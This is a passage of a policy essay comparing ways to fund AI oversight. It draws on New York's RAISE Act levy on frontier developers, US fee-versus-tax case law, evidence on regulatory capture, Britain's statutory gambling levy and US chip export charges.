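The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, keeps the register. The department has much stronger powers over the insurers, banks and cryptocurrency firms it licenses than over AI developers. Under the state law reproduced in CounselStack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*, it can suspend a company's licence if a payment is 30 days late. The licence normally ends for good if the company still hasn't paid 90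 days after the notice. That power covers permissions granted under the financial services, banking and insurance laws. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law and grants no permission that the department could suspend.

#### The penalties

After a hearing, a developer that fails to file, or files false information and doesn't correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, or about 0.07 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large.

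If a developer fails to pay, the office can demand "an amount equal to the assessments owed". Davis Wright Tremaine reads this as recovery of the debt. On that reading, a developer that refused to pay a $5 million bill would eventually pay the same $5 million, only later. If the legislature meant a penalty on top of the debt, the developer would owe $10 million.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to submit a required document. The disclosure statement arguably counts as one. Another New York law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law, so a company that openly refused to register might face an injunction. The state has not explained how it would act against unregistered companies, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that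 a spokesperson declined to give details.

### Three ways to divide $15 million

Only large frontier developers pay. Smaller ones must also publish reports and disclose incidents, but the large developers cover the cost of handling that paperwork. A company whose models all stayed below the compute threshold would owe nothing.

The department must divide its costs among the payers in "pro rata shares", meaning in proportion, but section 1428 of the RAISE Act doesn't specify in proportion to what or give the department a standard for setting the shares. The older law sets insurers' shares by the premiums they collect in the state, and it requires the department to choose "just and reasonable" proportions for banks and cryptocurrency firms.

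Suppose the office costs $15 million a year and supervises three firms. Firm A has revenue of $350 billion, mostly from advertising, including $25 billion from AI. Firms B and C sell only AI and have revenue of $40 billion and $10 billion.

| $ million | Equal shares | By total revenue | By AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 5 | 13.1 | 5 |
| Firm B | 5 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Firm C | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |

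Equal shares are simple and make sense if reading one safety framework takes about as long as reading another. But they are hard on a newcomer with less revenue. A fourth developer that crossed the threshold with revenue of $501 million would owe $3.75 million, or 0.7 percent of its revenue. If shares were proportional to total revenue, it would owe about $19,000.

Total revenue is easy to check, and the Act already uses it to define which developers count as large. But dividing the cost by total revenue would make Firm A pay seven-eighths of it because of advertising sales, which have nothing to do with the office's work. AI revenue is more relevant but harder to separate from a company's other sales. None of these measures tracks risk, and Firm C might have the most dangerous model of the three.

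The department's practice with cryptocurrency firms suggests a compromise. CryptoSlate's *New York NYDFS Virtual Currency Assessment Regulation* describes a charge with two parts. One covers the basic cost of an examination. The other depends on whether a firm is classed as small, medium or large, based on how much currency it holds for its customers and how many transactions it makes in New York. Firms pay four estimated instalments, followed by a final correction based on what the department actually spent. If one company needs an unusually expensive investigation, the department can charge that company alone.

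For AI, the department could split $6 million equally and the other $9 million in proportion to AI revenue. Firm A would then pay $5 million, Firm B $6.8 million and Firm C $3.2 million. The department could also record its staff's hours and charge each developer for the time it takes up, though a company might then hesitate to send in a borderline incident report because it would be charged for the time staff spent on it.

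The department can settle this by regulation. It opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November, sets out the filing deadlines but gives no formula for the shares. The final cryptocurrency regulation came almost ten months after the change in the law, so developers may register before they know how the department will calculate their bills.

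The total is also uncertain. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget contains $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the Act. Divided equally among five developers, that would be about $2.1 million each. But the office is still small. Local radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September. Other bodies will share the work. A new centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will help review safety frameworks, and the attorney general has set up an AI enforcement unit. The Act lets the department recover "direct and indirect costs", but it is unclear whether these include any money it might pay to the centre or the enforcement unit.

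### Why cost recovery fits Tinbergen's rule

Under Section 1428, a developer must pay before it can lawfully operate. Tinbergen's rule doesn't count against tying payment to permission in this way, because the rule applies to independent targets and the revenue target here depends on the safety target.

Suppose each point of strictness adds 2 to the safety index and costs the regulator $1.5 million in staff and testing. A government that wants an index of 20 sets strictness at 10 and needs $15 million. If it later wants an index of 24, it sets strictness at 12 and needs $18 million. The safety target always determines how much revenue is needed, so a formula can set the levy automatically. The rigid package in the earlier example failed because the amount of money the government wanted did not depend on the strictness of the standard.

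The arrangement stops working if the legislature also uses the levy to fund something other than oversight. If it wanted another $100 million for retraining, it would need $115 million in all. Under the same formula, raising that much would require increasing strictness to about 77, which nobody would choose for safety reasons. The legislature could instead charge developers for work the regulator hadn't done, but then the levy would no longer be cost recovery.

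A small levy also has little effect on what companies build. In the example, $15 million is 0.02 percent of the three firms' AI revenue. The office can collect unpaid shares as a debt, so it does not have to choose between shutting down a safe model and excusing its owner from paying.

However, an agency has less reason to keep its costs low when someone else automatically pays them. DIGIT can add reporting requirements by regulation, and developers pay for the work each one creates. The legislature's annual budget limits these costs, but section 1428 itself sets no cap.

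#### A heavier workload under the RAISE Act 2.0

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much tougher bill at the end of October. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would cover any frontier developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, even one with no products on sale. Developers would report every quarter how much of their AI research their models do. State-licensed independent examiners would check the companies' safety practices. DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer used for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop a model's deployment in New York.

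PYMNTS adds that the current maximum fines would apply to each day of a violation, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million.

The power to limit computing would bring New York much closer to licensing, because officials could restrict a developer that had met every filing and payment requirement. The state would also need engineers who could judge when a training run had become too dangerous. If hiring them tripled a $15 million budget, cost recovery would triple the developers' total bill without a separate vote on a tax. Splitting the cost in proportion to revenue would no longer work well, since a laboratory with no sales would pay nothing however much supervision it needed.

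The bill has not passed, and New York's two-year legislative term ends with the year, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January unless it passes in December. Federal action could make both versions moot. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York law a prime target for the Trump administration's campaign against state AI rules. If Congress or a court removed the Act's duties, it would also remove the costs that justify the levy.

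### The legal line between a fee and a tax

Keeping the levy within the cost of supervision can also affect whether a court treats it as a fee or a tax. In *San Juan Cellular v. Public Service Commission* (1992), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, described two extremes. A legislature imposes a classic tax on a large part of the public and spends the money on the whole community, while an agency imposes a classic regulatory fee on the companies it regulates and uses the money to pay for regulating them. When a charge falls between the two, courts look mainly at what the money is for. Puerto Rico's commission had charged a telephone company 3 percent of its gross revenue, and the court treated this as a fee because it paid for regulation, so a charge based on revenue can still be a fee.

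The distinction matters because the power to tax belongs to legislatures. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court considered the Federal Communications Commission's annual charge to cable companies of 30 cents per subscriber. It held that the agency could charge companies for the value they received from its work, but not for the benefits to the public, because that would come too close to taxation. Congress can give an agency wider powers if it does so clearly. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the court upheld charges that funded federal safety inspections of pipelines, whether they were fees or taxes. Congress had told officials which companies to charge and had capped the total at 105 percent of the programme's budget.

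New York's courts expect a fee to be reasonably related to the cost of the regulation it pays for. If the department spent $15 million on supervision and collected the same amount in fees, it would have a strong defence. If it instead collected $30 million and sent half to a retraining programme, developers could argue that it had imposed a tax. The legislature could still pass that charge itself, but it would have to enact it openly as a tax.

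European telecommunications law applies the same principle more exactly. Under the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018, a country's administrative charges on telecoms companies may, in total, cover only the cost of running and enforcing the authorisation system. Regulators must publish their costs and receipts each year and correct any difference. New York's Act does not require regulators to publish these figures, although doing so would help developers and the public spot overcharging.

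Governments can still tax the same companies for other purposes under the European limit. France introduced a 0.9 percent tax on telecoms operators' revenue in 2009, when it was restricting advertising on public television and needed to replace the income. The European Commission argued that this was an unlawful administrative charge. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2013, because the tax did not depend on the authorisation system. French operators therefore pay one charge that is tied to the regulator's costs and another whose rate parliament can change freely.

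### Does industry money make a regulator lenient?

The usual objection to cost recovery is that officials will go easy on the companies that pay their salaries. The best evidence on this comes from American drug regulation. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses them to hire reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the agency and the industry negotiate new goals.

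Reviews became much faster. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs that later left the market for safety reasons rose only slightly, from about 3.1 percent in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 percent in the eight years after.

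Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that reviewers approved many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. These drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a severe new warning. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain, with a range from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the data. If the finding is right, it suggests that the deadlines caused the problems rather than the fees, since companies also paid fees for the drugs approved early. But the industry had obtained the deadlines in exchange for the fees.

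Cassie Frank and colleagues (2014) later compared drugs approved before and after the fees began, using approvals from 1975 to 2009. They estimated that 26.7 percent of the drugs approved after the fees began would receive a severe warning or leave the market within 16 years, against 21.2 percent of earlier ones. The increase might reflect hastier approvals or a greater readiness by the agency to issue warnings.

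Even if the faster reviews let through more dangerous drugs, they may have saved lives overall. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from earlier access to new drugs, and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that later proved unsafe. The same bargain would look much worse for frontier AI if a single wrong approval could cause a catastrophe. Doctors can stop prescribing a bad drug, but withdrawing a model would be too late if it had already helped someone build a weapon.

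#### Nuclear power stations

Since 1990, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has recovered most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Applicants pay for reviews and inspections by the hour, at roughly $300 an hour in recent years. Operators also pay annual fees of about $5 million per reactor.

Congress decides the commission's budget first, and the commission then divides the cost. If the commission closes a reactor, its budget does not shrink, because the remaining operators make up the difference. This protects officials from a direct financial motive to keep a plant open. But the remaining operators pay more each time one leaves, and in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee for reactors. The effect would be larger with only a few frontier developers. If one of the three firms in the example left New York, each remaining firm's equal share would rise from $5 million to $7.5 million.

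The NRC has nevertheless been lenient at times. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of December so inspectors could look for cracks, but the agency let it run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The agency itself stood to lose no money, so removing the financial motive clearly isn't enough to make a regulator tough. Hourly fees also burden new companies with new designs the most, and in 2024 Congress ordered a lower rate for advanced reactors.

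#### Who chooses the inspector

Charging companies for their own oversight is more dangerous when they can take their money elsewhere. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American savings banks could change regulators by changing the type of charter they held. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the banks it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 percent of its revenue. A Senate investigation found that the office had known about serious problems at Washington Mutual for years before the bank failed in 2008, but had done little about them. An AI regulator funded by five developers would depend on each for an average of 20 percent of its income.

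An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the question more directly. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported falsely that plants met the pollution standard. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some of the plants for a different system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to make these false reports, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, but it does show that private inspectors can become much more honest when the companies they inspect no longer choose or pay them.

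New York's current levy does well on this test. Developers can't choose another office, negotiate what it does or lawfully withhold their share. The RAISE Act 2.0's examiners would need similar protection. If developers could pick and pay their own examiners, a state licence would guarantee that an examiner was qualified, but not that they were willing to lose a client.

### A standards body paid for by the labs, or a public institute

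Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a national alternative in July 2026. According to TechCentral, it is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight and at the industry's expense. AI companies would fund a standards body to test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

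The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, warned that voluntary compliance produces only "a suggestion, not a standard".

The funding would be riskier in the voluntary stage than later, because a laboratory that disliked a result could stop sending its models, and perhaps its money. Once passing became compulsory, the plan would amount to a licence, and the body would depend on its applicants for its budget. Compulsory contributions and a total set by the government would remove much of the danger. The independent majority would also help, depending on who appointed it. The drug evidence suggests that if the companies negotiated a firm 30-day limit in return for their money, reviewers might rush their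 decisions in the last week, so the body should be able to extend a review when it has real doubts.

Britain pays for testing from general taxation. Its AI Security Institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to a Bloomberg column published by Mint. It employs more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join. Its American counterpart receives $10 million a year, slightly less than New York has budgeted to carry out one state law.

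| Body | Who pays | Access to models | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's DIGIT | Large frontier developers, by law | Receives reports, with no power to test models | None under the current Act |
| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier developers | Voluntary at first, later required | None at first, later by failing a model |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Voluntary | None |

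The British institute has no commercial reason to please developers, but it needs their goodwill because they decide whether it sees a model before release. It might write a lenient report to keep that access, just as an evaluator paid by developers might to keep its fees. A law requiring developers to hand over their models would remove that dependence at no cost to the Treasury.

Public funding also exposes the budget to political pressure. A government that wants to save money or please the AI industry can cut the institute's £66 million in any spending review. Under a cost-recovery levy, a cut would save taxpayers nothing, but a government could still make one to please the industry. Developers would also have a new reason to lobby for a smaller regulator, because they would be paying for it.

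## From licence condition to levy: gambling in Great Britain

New York's levy will pay only for supervision. Great Britain charges gambling companies for more than that, including research into gambling harm, campaigns to prevent it and treatment for people who cannot stop. Until March 31, 2025, the companies' licences required them to contribute, and since April 6, 2025, they have owed a statutory levy instead.

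### A duty to pay any amount

The Gambling Commission licenses casinos, betting companies, bingo halls and lotteries, as well as the firms that supply their software and machines. Its licence code required every operator to give money each year to organisations working on gambling harm. But the Commission had no legal power to set the amount, as the UK government's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy* explained in 2023. Operators could therefore comply with a token gift, and some gave as little as £1, according to the government's 2023 press release *Major reform of gambling laws to protect vulnerable users in smartphone era*.

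In Tinbergen's terms, the Commission had an instrument it could only turn on or off. It could require a company to pay something, but it could not raise the amount when charities needed more.

Donations still rose from around £10 million in 2019 to around £50 million in 2023, because the largest companies volunteered more. In July 2019, after meetings with the culture secretary, five of them promised to raise their contributions in steps from 0.1 to 1 percent of gross gambling yield (the money customers stake minus their winnings). Mergers later reduced the five to four. SBC News' *GambleAware receives £49.5m in voluntary donations in 2023/24* (2024) reports that these four gave £46.6 million to GambleAware, the charity that distributed most of the money, and all other donors together gave £2.9 million. A company with a yield of £500 million would pay £5 million a year at the promised 1 percent,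 while a rival of the same size could meet the same licence condition with £1.

Charities also had trouble predicting their income. The table uses the returns published in the Gambling Commission's *List of organisations for operator contributions* (2021), which the Commission updated until August 2025.

| £ million | All recipients | GambleAware | GamCare | All recipients, January to March only |
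|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 39.7 | 34.7 | 1.8 | 25.3 |
| 2022–23 | 53.6 | 46.6 | 1.2 | 36.5 |
| 2023–24 | 58.0 | 50.3 | 2.9 | 29.0 |
| 2024–25 | 36.4 | 24.3 | 6.6 | 9.4 |

Until 2024–25, operators gave at least half of each year's money in the final quarter. That year, most of the usual last-minute donations were not made, and the total fell by more than a third. Louie French, a Conservative spokesman, had predicted in a January 2025 committee debate that companies would cut their donations because their first levy bills were due that October (Hansard, *Draft Gambling Act 2005 (Operating Licence Conditions) (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2025). The figures fit his prediction, although the large operators' four-year pledge to GambleAware was also due to end in 2024.

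Donors could choose who received their money. From 2020 they had to choose from a list of approved organisations, because the Commission had found that some earlier recipients had no clear link to gambling harm. But the list had more than a dozen names, and donors could switch between them. In the final year GambleAware's receipts halved, while those of GamCare, which runs the national helpline, more than doubled.

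The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, says in an article on PoliticsHome that its members had no say in how charities spent the money. That may be right, but a charity whose donors can give elsewhere next year still has a reason not to offend them. The government did not try to prove that companies had changed what any charity did, but it spoke of a "perception" of industry influence, which was damaging in itself. In April 2022, NHS England stopped accepting GambleAware's £1.2 million a year for specialist clinics because the money came from the industry voluntarily.

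### Rates, shares and the first bill

The Gambling Act 2005 allowed ministers to impose a levy, but none did so for 20 years. *The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (2025) then set the amounts.

| Share of gross gambling yield | Who pays |
|---|---|
| 1.1 percent | Online casinos, betting and bingo, and suppliers of gambling software |
| 0.5 percent | Casinos and betting shops |
| 0.2 percent | Bingo halls, adult arcades, and bookmakers at racecourses and dog tracks |
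| 0.1 percent | Family arcades, pool betting, machine suppliers and, on a different base, charity lotteries |

If an online casino takes £100 million in stakes and returns £95 million in winnings, its yield is £5 million and it owes a levy of £55,000. A land-based casino with the same yield owes £25,000. Ministers said they set different rates because some online products have higher rates of problem gambling and businesses with premises have higher costs.

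The UK government did not present the levy as a corrective charge, however. It conceded in its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) that officials knew too little to make the industry repay what gambling harm costs society. They based their target of £90 million to £100 million a year on the cost of comparable services in other areas of health. When the Commission calculated that the rates first proposed would raise only about £84 million, ministers increased the rates slightly, without needing to change a safety rule.

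The first bills multiplied yield from July 2024 to March 2025 by one and a third, to scale nine months up to a year. This did not add an extra third to the levy, as French told the committee it did. An online operator that earned £30 million in those months owed 1.1 percent of £40 million, or £440,000. A business that earned more in winter than in spring would have paid somewhat more than on a full year's figures.

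A ministerial statement in Hansard (2025) put the levy's first-year receipts at just under £120 million, subject to final checks. That is twice the donations received in the best year and more than three times those received in the last. The final figure may be lower because, according to the Gambling Commission's guidance to operators, *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025), the Commission had also invoiced operators for income from customers abroad. It later decided that the levy covered only customers in Great Britain, cancelled those invoices and promised refunds by the end of February 2026. Innovate UK's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* gives the 20 percent share for research as £22.1 million, which implies a total of about £110 million. The refunds could explain much of the difference. Even the lower total exceeds the target and is about 0.7 percent of the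 industry's yield.

Research gets 20 percent of the levy money, prevention 30 percent and treatment 50 percent. Ministers set these shares as policy and can change them without amending the regulations, whereas officials would need a new law to exceed the cap on training in Casar's token tax bill. The 2005 Act still limits spending to gambling harm and the aims of gambling regulation.

### Losing a licence over an unpaid bill

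The levy has its own rate and purpose, but the Commission enforces it through the licence. According to the explanatory note to *The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025*, the Gambling Act treats an unpaid levy as an unpaid annual licence fee, and the Commission must revoke the licence of an operator that fails to pay such a fee, unless the failure is due to an administrative error.

This is a far stronger threat than New York's. An online operator with a yield of £100 million that refused to pay its £1.1 million would lose the right to earn the other £98.9 million. The penalty is also the same for every debt above the £10 exemption limit. A betting shop business with a yield of £2,200 owes £11 and could also lose its licence.

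Parliament decided in advance that even a safe company must lose its licence over an unpaid bill. Because revocation is compulsory, an operator can't use its good safety record to bargain with the Commission, and the Commission can't overlook a late payment in return for better conduct. The drawback is that the Commission has no milder penalty for a small debt or a company in temporary difficulty.

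Tying the levy to the licence also determined who had to pay it. The Act applies the levy to every holder of an operating licence, so ministers could not exempt the lotteries that charities run to raise funds. They considered a zero rate but concluded that it would amount to an exemption. A casino that also needs a licence to maintain its gaming machines is charged separately for each licence. The licence categories, which Parliament had created to regulate different activities, now served as tax categories as well.

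Small firms posed a similar problem. The government first proposed to exempt licensees with a yield below £500,000, then found that this would exempt about 80 percent of them. It cut the threshold to a levy bill of £10, which brought in many independent bookmakers and bingo halls. A levy with its own list of payers could have exempted these firms without raising the question of whether they still needed a licence.

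### Stake limits went through separately

On January 29, 2025, the same committee of MPs considered the levy and a new safety rule for online slot machines. The rule limits each bet to £5, or £2 for players aged 18 to 24. The chair asked whether members wanted to consider the two sets of regulations together, and they said no. The chair stopped Iain Duncan Smith, a Conservative campaigner for gambling reform, when his speech moved from stake limits to the levy.

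The committee approved the stake limits without a vote. It then approved the levy by 11 votes to 4, after French argued that it would hurt small bookmakers and the charities that already treated gamblers. If the government had put both measures in one regulation, French's side would have had to either oppose a safety rule its own party had proposed or accept a levy it disliked. The government had enough votes to win either way. In the US Senate, where a levy may need 51 votes and a licensing law 60, combining them could decide whether either passes.

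The limits took effect in April and May 2025. PressGiochi's *Regno Unito. Nel Q3 2025-2026, il GGY si è attestato a £1,5* (2026) compares the last three months of 2025 with the same months of 2024. There were 16 percent fewer slot sessions lasting more than an hour, although some operators had changed how they measured a session. Online slot yield rose by 10 percent to £788 million, which at the levy rate of 1.1 percent would add about £8.7 million to the next bill. The safety rule and the levy did not conflict in this case, but the figures do not show how much yield would have risen without the limits.

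A stricter rule might reduce what the levy raises. In September 2026, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising and accepted that the ban would shrink the industry. If every operator's yield fell by 10 percent, a levy that raises £120 million would raise £12 million less. Ministers could recover the money by raising the average rate from about 0.7 to 0.8 percent of yield. They might have to, at least for some years, because people who became addicted before the ban would still need treatment.

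Two other charges are set separately. Licence fees fund the regulator, and Racing Post's *Industry warns of growing financial pressures* reports an overall increase of 25 percent from October 1, 2026, with reductions for more than 1,100 smaller operators. Gambling duties go to the general budget, and in April 2026 the Treasury raised the duty on online gaming from 21 to 40 percent of operators' profits. Neither change required a new levy rate or stake limit. But operators pay the total, and the Betting and Gaming Council argues that the combined cost helps illegal sites, which pay nothing. Such combined effects are why Tinbergen advised reviewing all the instruments together, even when different officials control them.

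The Commission has also separated fines from charity funding, so charities no longer gain when a gambling company breaks a safety rule. An operator that broke the rules could previously agree to pay a good cause instead of a penalty. Three such payments in 2024–25 came to £2.8 million, according to the Gambling Commission's *Trust Statement 2024 to 2025*. PressGiochi's *UK, Gambling Commission* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission decided to send such payments to the Treasury's general fund, to avoid creating a second funding system beside the levy.

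### The cost of changing systems

Vixio's *GambleAware’s Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* (July 2025) reported that the charity GambleAware would close by March 2026 because most of its funding was moving to the levy. In England, the health service took over commissioning treatment, a health department office took over prevention, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, took over research.

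The levy money reached recipients slowly. Operators had to pay before October 1, 2025, but in mid-December the Commission was still working out with the culture department how to distribute the money. English charities could not draw prevention grants until April 2026. GamCare kept £16 million in reserve to protect its services during the transition, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026). The six-month wait would have been much harder for a smaller charity without savings.

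Some charities also missed out on the first round of grants. An opinion article, LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), complains that officials rejected newer, independent groups on vague grounds of eligibility or "due diligence", while older charities with reserves built from industry donations passed. *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the health department's list had grown to 40 organisations by November. One of the latest additions was Gambling with Lives, a charity founded by bereaved families that campaigns for tougher rules. Its inclusion is some evidence that officials had no policy of excluding the industry's critics, but it doesn't settle whether the earlier refusals were fair.

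Vixio also said that research might become political. The culture department sets the levy and directs how its proceeds are divided, but it also wants the gambling industry to grow. A minister could be tempted to reduce research's share after an embarrassing study. UKRI, rather than the department, selects most of the projects, which provides some protection. Under the old system, the suspicion was that the companies had influence over research. Duncan Smith asked ministers to keep GambleAware out of the new research programme because he thought it was too close to them.

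So far the spending is easier to trace than its effects. UKRI has paid for a national research centre led by four universities, 19 research partnerships and 32 quick reviews of existing evidence. Scotland received £7.9 million for prevention and treatment, and the Scottish Government's *Reducing gambling harms* lists grants such as £1.07 million to the RCA Trust, a charity, for counselling and rehabilitation. It will take years to learn whether fewer people come to harm. The government expects to complete its first formal review by 2030.

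### The Building Safety Levy

On October 1, 2026, England began to collect another levy through a safety system, the Building Safety Levy. The fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people in 2017, revealed dangerous cladding on many other blocks of flats, and the levy should raise about £3.4 billion over ten years towards repairs. Developers pay it on new homes, at rates from about £13 per square metre in County Durham to about £100 in Kensington and Chelsea. They pay half the rate on land that already had buildings on it, and nothing on affordable housing or schemes of fewer than ten homes.

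Building control inspectors check that construction meets safety regulations. A developer can't get the certificate that completes this process until it has paid the levy. For example, a developer that builds 100 flats of 70 square metres each, in an area where the rate is £40 per square metre, owes £280,000. If it doesn't pay, its block could pass every fire check and still have no certificate, which would make the flats hard to sell.

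The sanction is narrower than the one for gambling companies, because an unpaid bill delays only one of the developer's buildings. It also applies when the developer most wants approval, so the authorities should seldom have to pursue payment. Central government receives the proceeds, so inspectors do not earn more by approving more buildings.

But the levy does not depend on how safe the new building is. The developer of a well-designed block pays the same as the developer of one that barely meets the regulations, and the money goes to repair someone else's cladding. A similar charge on each new AI model, due before release, would be easy to collect, but it would give a developer a reason to keep selling an old model instead of replacing it with a safer one.

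### Collecting from a handful of developers

The old licence condition resembles current AI funding in the United States. Anthropic promised the government computing power and staff for testing when Fable 5 returned, but nobody else has to match the offer, and Anthropic sets the amount. A statute that required every frontier developer to "contribute to safety research" would have the same weakness as the gambling code. A developer with $40 billion of revenue that gave 1 percent would pay $400 million, while a competitor could comply by paying a dollar. Congress would have to set a rate or give an agency clear power to do so.

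It should also avoid basing that rate on what developers have given before. Britain first planned to hold its four largest gambling companies at 1 percent while the rate for all others rose over three years. The four objected that this would penalise them for having contributed voluntarily, and ministers accepted that a merger or sale could change which companies belonged in the category. With only five or ten frontier developers, a single merger would matter even more. Developers would also have reason to stop giving if they expected their donations to determine their levy rate.

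The dispute over foreign customers would be much larger for AI. British gambling law could rely on where a person was when placing a bet. An AI developer might train a model in Texas, run it in Ireland and sell it to a German company whose staff use it in Brazil. If half of a developer's $40 billion in revenue came from abroad, a 3 percent levy would raise $1.2 billion if it covered worldwide revenue but $600 million if it covered only domestic revenue. Legislators should decide which revenue the levy covers before the first invoices go out.

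Compulsory revocation for non-payment is the part of the British system least suited to frontier AI. If the Gambling Commission closes one betting site, its customers can bet elsewhere the same evening, and a rival pays the levy on their losses. A hospital that has built its software around one AI model can't switch so quickly, and the government may be a customer too. A large developer could therefore doubt that officials would ever revoke its licence. If they did, millions of people would lose a safe model over a debt that a court could collect. The government should first charge interest on late payments and use ordinary debt recovery, and suspend a licence only if the developer persistently refuses to pay.

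Levy funding would also give AI researchers less independence from developers than it gives gambling researchers from betting companies. A researcher with a grant from UKRI can interview gamblers, survey the public and study health records without asking a betting company. But a researcher can't test an unreleased AI model unless the developer provides access. A levy could pay the researcher's salary, but a legislature that wanted the test to happen would also have to make access a licence condition.

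## Permission in return for payment: US chip exports to China

A British gambling company first qualifies for a licence and then owes a levy at a published rate. In August 2025 the Trump administration linked permission and payment much more loosely. It had been withholding licences to export certain AI chips to China on security grounds, and it agreed to grant them if the sellers, Nvidia and AMD, gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. Both companies sell chips rather than build frontier models, but the case matters for frontier AI because officials attached a payment to a security decision.

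### Fifteen percent by agreement

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly because China could use them to train models for its military. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence even for the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer had buyers for. The government granted licences in August. According to DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay 15% of China chip sale revenues*, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China as a condition of getting the licences, and the administration had not decided how to use the money.

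According to Fortune's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025), President Trump said he first asked for a rate of 20 percent and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, talked him down to 15. Trump also called the H20 "obsolete", which would be a reason to allow the sales without payment.

The government had barely formalised the arrangement in law. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said later that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had not published a regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia warned investors that such a request could lead to litigation.

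The sums were small in any case. Nvidia reported about $60 million in revenue under the August licences in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its February 2026 annual report. It had shipped $4.6 billion of similar chips to China in the three months to April 2025. Fifteen percent of the $60 million would be about $9 million, and Nvidia's account of the licences does not mention paying it.

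### Twenty-five percent through a testing rule

In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent. This time the administration published two documents, and both took effect on January 15, 2026.

The Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced a presumption that officials would refuse applications to export such chips to China with a review of each application on its merits. The rule imposes no charge, but the exporter has to show that the sales will not delay American orders and that China will receive no more than half as much computing power from that chip model as American customers have. Buyers must screen their own customers to keep out military users. An independent laboratory must carry out checks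 in the United States on samples from every shipment.

The presidential proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) imposes the charge, a 25 percent duty on imports of such chips. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses. It also rules out drawback, the refund importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

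The law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains how the two documents fit together. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, and US officials still presume that they will refuse direct shipments to China from abroad. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States for testing, and owes the duty when they arrive. The duty on a $27,000 chip is $6,750. Nvidia has to pay it before the chip leaves for China and cannot get it back if the Chinese government refuses the delivery.

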